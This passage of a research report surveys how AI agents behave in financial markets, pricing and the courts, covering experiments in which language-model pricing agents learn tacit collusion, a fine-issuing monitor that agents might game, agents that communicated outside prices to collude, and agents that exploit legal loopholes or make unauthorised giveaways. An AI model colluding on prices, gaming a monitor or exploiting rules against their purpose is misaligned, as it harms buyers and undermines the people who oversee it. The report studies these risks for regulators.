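The two results on speed are compatible, because a rule that slows urgent sellers may help, but one that drives away buyers does harm. In Meng and Chen's simulation, the fast traders withdrew when the limits applied to them, and slower traders could not replace them. This result contradicted Meng and Chen's equations, which predicted a small benefit. In Kohli's model, the agents that needed to sell spread their orders over several days, and the market's capacity to absorb them recovered in between. But a formula sets that capacity, so traders in the model cannot decide to leave,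 as many did in the Flash Crash.

The models differ more on variety. Meng and Chen favour limiting the similarity of AI signals, whereas Kohli finds that only variety in risk settings and execution reduces market-wide falls. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes a similar distinction without testing it. It links varied models to more informative prices and closely coupled execution to herding. Having more providers could still limit the damage from a compromised one, which in Kohli's model was about 5.7 times as great at current concentration as in a diversified market.

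In Meng and Chen's model, people lose skill as they rely on AI, so limiting the weight of AI in decisions is also meant to protect their skills over the long term. Institutions took about eight simulated years to become dependent and more than 15 to recover, so a limit would work best if regulators introduced it early. The limit would be hard to enforce, because a manager can approve everything an agent recommends and still call the decision human.

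Both models keep the safeguards fixed during a run. Neither shows whether agents would learn to exploit them, as Chinese investors may have done by selling before a trading halt.

### What central banks are doing

In January 2026, a committee of the British parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April, saying it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study the risks. The tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

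Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave more detail in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on 30 June at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. She described experiments with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find features of an agent's design that could cause herding. The experiments can also test remedies, including changes to agents' objectives. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she is concerned that agents could cause a crash by all responding to a signal in the same way at the same moment.

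Breeden also doubted that people could approve everything agents do. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Her doubt is a reason not to rely on a person to stop a fast sell-off one order at a time. Meng and Chen's limit could still work, because it concerns how much weight an institution gives to AI overall.

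Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which work whatever kind of agent is selling. They also want firms to tell supervisors which types of AI they use and how they trained them. Supervisors could then check whether a market's agents learn from their own losses, as did the fund investors who redeemed too often. Kohli's results suggest that supervisors should collect trading data too. In 240 simulated economies, an index based on agents' combined orders, public returns and price impact predicted over half of the variation in extreme selling (an R² of 0.56), whereas the concentration of AI providers predicted none. Platforms could calculate the combined orders without revealing any client's trades, but they would have to agree, or be required, to share the totals.

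## Pricing agents, collusion and competition law

Sellers sometimes keep prices above the competitive level, or divide a market between them, without any agreement, which is called tacit collusion. The trading agents that learned to hold back from buying were an example from finance. Among shops and websites, tacit collusion usually depends on sellers watching each other's prices. If one seller undercuts the others, they retaliate by cutting their own prices, and after a while they all return to the high price. A seller that expects this may never undercut, so an outsider would see only stable, high prices.

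### When retaliation outweighs the gain

Suppose two sellers pay 1 for each unit they sell, and each one's weekly sales are

```
units = 13 − 2 × own price + rival's price
```

If both charge 5, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so 5 is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 7.

| Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Own profit | Rival's profit |
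|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

A seller that cuts its price from 7 to 5 earns 4 more in the first week than it would have at 7. If the rival then charges 5 forever, the undercutter earns 4 less in every later week. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit a week from now. At δ = 0.9, charging 7 forever is worth 360 and undercutting is worth 328. At δ = 0.4, charging 7 is worth 60 and undercutting is worth 61.3, so an impatient seller undercuts.

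Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for this kind of permanent retaliation:

```
δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)
```

D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit when both charge the high price, and N the profit at the competitive price. Here the threshold is (40 − 36) / (40 − 32) = 0.5, and each seller's δ must be at least that high. A lower collusive price is easier to sustain. If both charge 6, each earns 35 and could earn 36 by undercutting, so a δ of 0.25 is enough.

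Retaliation must also be long enough and likely enough to deter undercutting. One week of low prices costs the undercutter 4δ, less than the 4 it gained, but two weeks are enough if δ is at least 0.62. If the rival notices an undercut only half the time, but retaliates permanently when it does, δ must be at least 0.67.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning agents can learn this pattern by trial and error. Two agents that set prices in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the other, its rival retaliated, and both gradually returned to the high price. But learning was slow, and the researchers considered it complete only when the agents' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Other researchers argue that some of these high prices arise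 because the agents experiment too little, much like the hot stove effect among fund investors. In those cases, the prices would stay high even without the threat of retaliation.

Language models are already trained, so they could be used for pricing straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each 300-round run, the agents saw both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, and could leave themselves notes for the next round. Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the rival was a machine.

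In this market a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Agents told to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" earned close to monopoly profits, and some charged more than a monopolist would. The other version encouraged aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given this version charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When asked, agents in the first group also answered that lower prices increase sales, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

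Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the second version telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This should make collusion harder, but the average price was still 1.69. In a 2026 test with the newer GPT-5.2, agents with the first version charged 1.79.

### How much of this is retaliation

Fish and colleagues also tested whether agents kept prices up to avoid a price war. They returned to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set the next price. Across 3,024 trials, this raised prices by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. This is good evidence that the written plans affect prices, though each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

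The retaliation was mild. When a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, agents with the first version lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next round, and agents with the second version by about 0.2 cents. When the two versions competed, the agent that had been encouraged to undercut earned more than its rival. The agents may therefore have kept prices high because they wrongly expected undercutting to start a price war. If so, the high prices might not last once a seller tried undercutting and found that no price war followed.

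A later experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It ran four-seller markets with inexpensive models from four companies. If all four charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 per round. A seller that undercut the others by charging 1.50 earned 0.34, and the competitive profit was 0.08, so the threshold for δ is about 0.54. Google's Gemini tended to raise the market's price, but once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. In mixed markets, Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below Gemini and earned more.

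### Differences between sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they ran each condition ten times. They set each agent's patience in its instructions.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents that value only the current round | 1.47 | about 0% |
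| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 15% |

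The last three percentages differ from the published 36%, 11% and 3% because Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price in the same model falls to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 with more sellers. Five agents did not settle on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but buyers still paid noticeably more than under competition.

Differences in patience and information affected prices in the direction that theory predicts. A seller that values only the current round should always undercut, and one that cannot see its rival's prices cannot retaliate reliably. A difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, differences in patience and information again lowered prices, but the starting prices were much higher. Two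 patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, well above the monopoly price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was impatient and 42% above it when one lacked information.

Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiment, four sellers all using Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than single-model markets, and those that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

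How a firm deploys its model can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a price every round. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 rounds. Most conventional learning algorithms also reached that price, though some needed millions of rounds.

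Hiding rivals' prices does not always help buyers. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses sellers that estimate demand statistically from noisy sales data. If every seller ignores its rivals' prices and experiments too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. If all sellers take rivals' prices into account, which each has an incentive to do, prices converge to the competitive level. Seeing rivals' prices can therefore make statistical learners more competitive, although language-model agents can use the same information to coordinate.

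### Which markets resemble the experiments

Neighbouring petrol stations are probably the closest match, since they sell nearly identical products and display their prices. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the experiments in which similar agents compete with each other, though the stations' software may not have used a language model.

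Large online marketplaces are less like the two-seller experiment, because they have more sellers and new ones can enter easily. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated that experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. Adding a third seller that set prices at random pushed prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market. A real entrant would not price at random, but the result suggests that experiments with a fixed set of sellers may overstate how long high prices can last.

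In other respects the experiments may understate the danger, because their agents can communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues point to a test by the company Andon Labs in which language-model agents could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

### A monitor with fines

Evidence is mixed on whether instructing agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that telling patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion cut the price to 1.04, close to cost. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, while subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level.

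*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with outside enforcement. Two firms each produced two goods and chose quantities rather than prices. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language-model agents tend to divide this kind of market, with each firm specialising in one good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored such division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated the production of each good is, compared with what independent firms would choose.

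For enforcement they used a governance graph, a public list of the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. It works in four steps:

1. After each round, a program checks the public record for firms changing their output in step, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and high specialisation.
2. The first violation brings a warning.
3. Further violations bring fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two clean rounds earn a credit that reduces a fine.
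4. Persistent violators can be suspended, for example for five rounds.

Every round, the firms read a notice stating their current status, what the monitor was checking and how to recover. The design requires the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If dividing the market gains a firm 100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must be at least 400.

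The experiment covered six combinations of models, with 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the average score for every combination of models. The written ban made no reliable difference, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The anti-collusion instruction had a very different effect on the same model in the pricing experiment. One possible reason is that a firm told not to collude on price can comply by charging less, whereas a firm that specialises in the good it makes most cheaply may not regard specialising as collusion.

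The result is strong evidence that agents respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit. The monitor and the collusion score both measure concentration and specialisation, so firms could improve their score by avoiding the patterns that triggered fines, even if prices stayed high. Conversely, a market can score as collusive even when its buyers pay less than they would if the firms acted independently. In Lin and colleagues' study, a typical division had one firm producing about 80 units of a good and the other about 5, which would count as severe collusion. With the demand curve used there, those 85 units sell at a price of 57.5. If the firms' costs were 40 and 50, independent firms would produce only about 73 units and charge 63.3.

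Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that profits fell under the governance graph, but fines account for part of the fall. The monitor issued 427 fines and sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of penalties often failed to prevent violations. The researchers also acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. The firms had little opportunity to do so, because the rules stayed the same and each run started afresh. Researchers could run a tougher test by letting agents practise against the monitor over many runs, then judging the outcome by prices and by measures the monitor does not use.

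### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition authorities cannot automatically fine sellers for similar behaviour. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. If two sellers watch each other and independently decide not to cut prices, they have made no agreement. The US Supreme Court has called such tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". European Union law also covers looser "concerted practices", but firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do.

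This gap exists partly because a court can order firms to stop meeting or exchanging price lists, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. Courts therefore look for evidence beyond parallel prices, such as messages between the firms or conduct that would make no sense without an agreement. Pricing agents that learn separately may leave no such evidence, and their owners may not know what the agents are doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the reply was no. Several sellers could get the same reassurance, use the model in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

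In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves, such as those that punish a rival for cutting its price. Such a ban would be easier to apply to a program with an explicit retaliation rule than to language models, which retaliated only mildly in the experiments and whose instructions looked harmless. Deciding whom to penalize would also be hard. In Lee's mixed markets, a penalty for leading prices upwards would fall mainly on sellers using Gemini, although the sellers that followed them earned more.

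### RealPage

Collusion cases are easier to bring when competitors share an intermediary. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The government could cite the landlords' contracts with RealPage and their exchange of information, so it did not have to prove that independent algorithms had colluded. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month.

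The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It would also change features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept an outside monitor. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. In a separate class action by tenants, Greystar and 25 other property companies agreed in October 2025 to pay a total of about $141 million.

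Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal information as support for restricting private lease data. The comparison is loose, because the settlement still lets landlords look up advertised rents. In the experiment, two agents that could see each other's public prices charged 22% more than the competitive price. Private lease data may matter for a different reason, since it can reveal unadvertised discounts. Without it, a landlord is less likely to notice a rival undercutting, so landlords must put more weight on future profits to sustain a high rent.

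### The California and New York statutes

California was one of two states that changed their laws in October 2025. Its AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' public or private data. The law prohibits using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the method's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's initial complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

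New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It prohibits software that gathers data from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow such recommendations can also be liable. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that a recommended rent is speech protected by the US Constitution and that the law was too broad because it covered advice based on public data.

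Neither statute clearly covers the sellers in the experiments. California still requires an agreement or coercion, and New York's law concerns software that pools landlords' data. Two shops that independently chose language-model agents and let each agent read the other shop's website would probably break neither law, even if their prices rose to the monopoly level.

The effect of these laws on prices will be hard to measure. By October 2026, both had been in force for less than ten months, while many leases last a year. RealPage's lawyer also said the federal settlement approved product changes that the company had already made or planned, so some of the software changed before the statutes applied. Comparing rents before and after the statutes took effect could therefore miss part of the lawsuits' effect or attribute it to the statutes. Tracking rents from before the first lawsuits, both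 in buildings that used the software and in similar buildings that never did, would give a better estimate.

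## Courts and legal rules under pressure from agents

Legislatures wrote the pricing statutes after lawsuits against one company and its customers drew attention to the problem. Agents can also affect the law without a prominent case. They can lower the cost of preparing claims so much that courts receive many more of them, find gaps in written rules, and cause disputes that existing law doesn't clearly settle.

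### The cost of suing as a filter

In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions because it was receiving five times as many as usual, many of them machine-written. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, point out that US federal courts can't stop accepting cases, and only Congress can add judges. Courts depend partly on the expense and effort of suing to keep out small or weak claims. The federal filing fee is $405, but for someone without a lawyer, the harder part is writing a complaint that explains why the court has jurisdiction, which law the defendant broke and which facts make the claim plausible.

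Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the decision as a choice between hiring a lawyer, suing without one and doing nothing. Suppose a lawyer costs 4,000 and wins 60% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 20% of the time. For a claim worth v, the expected gains are

```
hire a lawyer:      0.6v − 4,000
represent oneself:  0.2v − cost of drafting
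do nothing:         0
```

If drafting takes time and effort worth 1,000, people represent themselves when the claim is worth between 5,000 and 7,500. They drop smaller claims and hire a lawyer for larger ones. If AI reduces the drafting effort to 200, the range widens to between 1,000 and 9,500. The claims between 1,000 and 5,000 are new to the court, but people would have brought those between 7,500 and 9,500 anyway, with a lawyer.

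Cheaper drafting can also lead people to bring weaker claims. If suing for 50,000 costs 1,000, it is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least 2%. If the cost falls to 200, a 0.4% chance is enough.

### Self-represented filings since 2023

Shah and Levy, Zhang and colleagues, and Cohen-Sasson (*The New Pro Se*, 2026) all measured self-representation in federal civil cases. Their main figures exclude prisoners' petitions because most prisoners have always represented themselves.

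| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% (fiscal years 2005–2022) | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Cohen-Sasson | Share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff | 11.33% (before ChatGPT's release in November 2022) | 16.94% (after the release) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Change since fiscal year 2022, relative to prisoners' petitions | | +0.3 points in 2023, +1.5 in 2024 and +6.6 in 2025 |

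The studies use the same official records, so their agreement confirms the size of the rise but not its cause. The increase came from people who sued without a lawyer. According to Shah and Levy, cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those in which only the defendant was self-represented fell. Cases brought by lawyers did not fall sharply, so there is little sign that people were mainly replacing their lawyers with chatbots.

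### How much of the rise is due to AI

The types of case that increased fit the drafting explanation. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but hardly changed in intellectual property, where a plaintiff needs specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and a claim is a one-page form. Drafting had presumably never been much of an obstacle there.

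The comparison with prisoners helps rule out changes that affect everyone in a court district, such as a new filing fee, but it is less helpful for measuring the size of the effect. About nine in ten prisoners' petitions were already filed without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which enlarged the difference between the groups. Zhang and colleagues still found a large increase after removing the earlier trend (5.7 points) and on a scale that allows for shares close to 100%. Zhang and both coauthors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

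Two of the studies also looked for AI-written text in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and underrepresents self-represented plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson instead scored self-represented complaints on three features of machine-written text: even sentence lengths, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

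That is less than the growth in filings. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after the release than before, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later filings. Part of the gap may come from people who edit the machine's text or use a chatbot only for advice, which neither method can reliably detect. But the growth may also have other causes, and some people who used AI would have sued anyway.

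Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other explanations for the increase in self-represented litigation. One is economic hardship, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This doesn't fit the records well, because the increase was among plaintiffs, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their fees waived fell from 42% to 36%. The other is the federal government's retreat from enforcement in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation. People who would have relied on these agencies may have sued for themselves instead. This would explain the jump in 2025 and the rise in civil rights cases, but not the rise in 2024. The comparison with prisoners can't rule it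 out, because the change mostly affected people outside prison. AI therefore probably caused part of the increase, but the studies can't show how large a part.

### More work for the same judges

Each motion, response or order adds an entry to a case's docket, the court's record of the proceedings. Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before ChatGPT. There were more cases, and the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers, it also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Both sides may be using AI to write more, which would increase judges' work even if the number of cases stopped growing. Cases were not yet taking longer.

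AI has made complaints easier to draft, but self-represented plaintiffs still rarely win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research that they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. In Shah and Levy's data, they still won outright in under 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, and judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without them, even though the complaints with signs of AI cited more law. The two studies' dismissal rates are compatible, because if 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

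The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, so the extra filings probably moved some money to claimants as well as taking up judges' time.

### How courts have responded

Courts have mostly responded to false citations rather than to the number of claims. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had not drafted their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. Other judges issued similar orders. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. Courts can also punish litigants under existing rules. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database with 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two in February 2025.

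Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If a plaintiff offered an agent's estimate of her lost earnings this way, the judge could admit it only if it was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, if the Supreme Court adopted it and Congress did not block it.

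None of these measures replaces the old filter, because a plaintiff can sign a certificate in a minute. A higher filing fee would deter more claims, but it would also affect people who don't use AI. In the earlier example, an extra fee of 800 would bring an AI user's total cost back to 1,000, so only claims above 5,000 would again be worth filing. For someone who drafts without AI, that threshold would rise from 5,000 to 8,000, and that person would need to hire a lawyer. Fee waivers protect some people on low incomes, but the more people qualify, the less the fee reduces filings.

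Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or specialised triage procedures, or letting judges use AI themselves. Either could let courts handle more cases without making it harder to sue. But if cases moved faster, more people might find suing worthwhile, which would offset some of the gain.

### Finding gaps in rules

An agent can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as the language model trained by Liu, Mou and colleagues did. It rediscovered about 61% of the historical loopholes, but it might do worse on a new statute, because its training data may have included discussions of the old ones.

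A legislature could run the same kind of search on a bill before voting on it. In 2022, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search draft tax rules for ways to avoid tax. If a draft had 20 loopholes and the search found 61% of them, the drafters could close about 12, leaving about eight. Taxpayers with a similar model would probably miss many of those too, but someone with a better model or more time might find them. Each fix could also create a new loophole, so the drafters would need to test the final text again.

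Courts can close some gaps in the law without waiting for an amendment. Under the US economic substance doctrine, they can deny the tax benefits of a transaction that has no substantial purpose apart from tax and doesn't meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position. A broad standard like this is harder to get around than a list of forbidden transactions, but a judge has to examine each case. If some agents arrange many doubtful transactions while others fill the courts with claims, judges will have less time for each one.

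### When no law applies

People sometimes sue over conduct that no law forbids. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with language-model agents playing a company and three workers in an isolated town. The company tried to maximise profit. The workers' welfare rose with their cash, hourly wage and the company's spending on safety, and fell with their working hours. Everyone acted twice a month for four months, and another language model determined the results.

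Language models also ran the legal system, in four steps:

1. A worker or the company files a lawsuit.
2. The judge checks whether the conduct broke an existing law. If no law applies, there is no penalty.
3. At set intervals, the legislature reviews lawsuits, especially those that failed for lack of a law, and may add, change or remove rules.
4. Later cases come under the new rules, and an enforcement module sets the penalties.

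A lawsuit can change the law even if the plaintiff loses. In one setting, the town began without laws. Workers sued at first, but the company ignored them, so they turned to protests and strikes. In the second month, the legislature began to fill the gaps in the law, and suing became more useful. The company then turned to practices the rules still allowed. For example, if a new law fined it for withholding wages, it could save money by cutting safety spending instead. Wang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. The workers' welfare became steadier once the legislature had closed the most common gaps.

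The researchers ran each setting six times. The averages below are on the simulation's own welfare scale, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Comparison | Workers' average welfare |
|---|---|
| No legal system | 58.75 (11.80) |
| Laws develop from nothing | 67.52 (7.21) |
| Basic labour laws from the start, suing is free | 74.72 (7.35) |
| Basic labour laws from the start, suing costs a fee and counts as absence from work | 69.63 (9.46) |

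Without a legal system, workers did slightly better at first because strikes and sabotage won concessions. The company then offered individual workers bonuses, and in seven of the eight cases where it did, fewer than two workers kept protesting. When suing was costly, workers went to work more and were worse off on average. But if the standard deviations describe differences between the six runs, chance could easily explain both differences in welfare.

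Weaker enforcement had a clearer effect. In a corrupt version of the town without initial laws, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. With the law in its favour, the company cut safety spending and lengthened working hours. The rise in the company's lawsuits is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is probably the simulation's most reliable numerical result.

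Wang and colleagues also gave 10,000 agents with varied backgrounds a chance to commit a crime. None of the agents who thought serious consequences were likely did so. Wang and colleagues say the simulated crime rates largely match official statistics, but one of the two models chose assault 41% of the time in a country with a recorded rate of 0.03% per person. Even the closer matches are hard to interpret, because they compare one choice in a tempting situation with a whole population's crime rate. The town is better evidence of how a failed lawsuit can lead to legislation, although its legislature had no voters or lobbyists and could act within weeks.

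### Who answers for an agent

Courts must also decide cases in which software caused the dispute. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

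An AI agent can make deals as well as give wrong information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending machine that a Claude agent ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. The agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. If a customer talked such an agent into a gift that its owner would never have approved, a court might have to decide whether the owner could demand it back.

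Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers a starting point. It covers an agent's authority, duty of loyalty and duty to pass on information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies these concepts to an AI agent whose owner tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for approval or whether it may delegate work to other agents, but agency law has long dealt with instructions this vague.

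An employer can pay an employee a commission, check their work or sue them for damages. Kolt argues that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. An AI agent also has no savings, so damages have to come from a person or a company. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them.

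Finding the responsible person can be difficult if an owner can shut down an agent after a judgment and start an identical one under another name. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a permanent digital identity that its owner cannot transfer. The paper compares this to maritime law, under which a claimant can proceed against a ship even when its owner is far away or unknown. Unlike a ship, which is worth money and can be seized by a court, a copy of a program may be worth nothing, so an identity would help a claimant only if it led to an owner, a deposit or an insurance policy.

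### The EU AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as "AI systems" under the European Union's AI Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. One listed use is the administration of justice, which covers tools that help judges interpret facts and law. An agent that drafts claims for the public would not fall under that use, even if it filed enough claims to slow a court. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

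The Act is also based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. An agent can gain access to new tools after deployment, and its behaviour may depend on the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the business using it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. These obligations can cover the model behind an agent, but the developer may know little about what a customer's agent is doing in a particular market or court.

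### Agents that must obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for placing legal duties on the agents themselves. In high-stakes settings such as government, an agent would serve its owner only within the law and refuse illegal orders. It could have these duties without having rights or being a legal person. The proposal relies on language models' ability to read ordinary legal texts, so programmers would not have to translate every statute into code. Preventing illegal acts is especially valuable where damages can't repair the harm or where the owner gives the illegal order.

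One objection to law-following agents is that they have more to gain from changing the law. Suppose a rule costs a firm 100 a year to follow. Breaking it would cost 30 in expected fines, and a series of lawsuits to narrow it would cost 60. An agent willing to break the law would choose the fines, while a law-following agent would choose the lawsuits, which would weaken the rule for everyone if they succeeded. The company in *Law in Silico* had a similar incentive and sued more often when the courts and the legislature favoured it.

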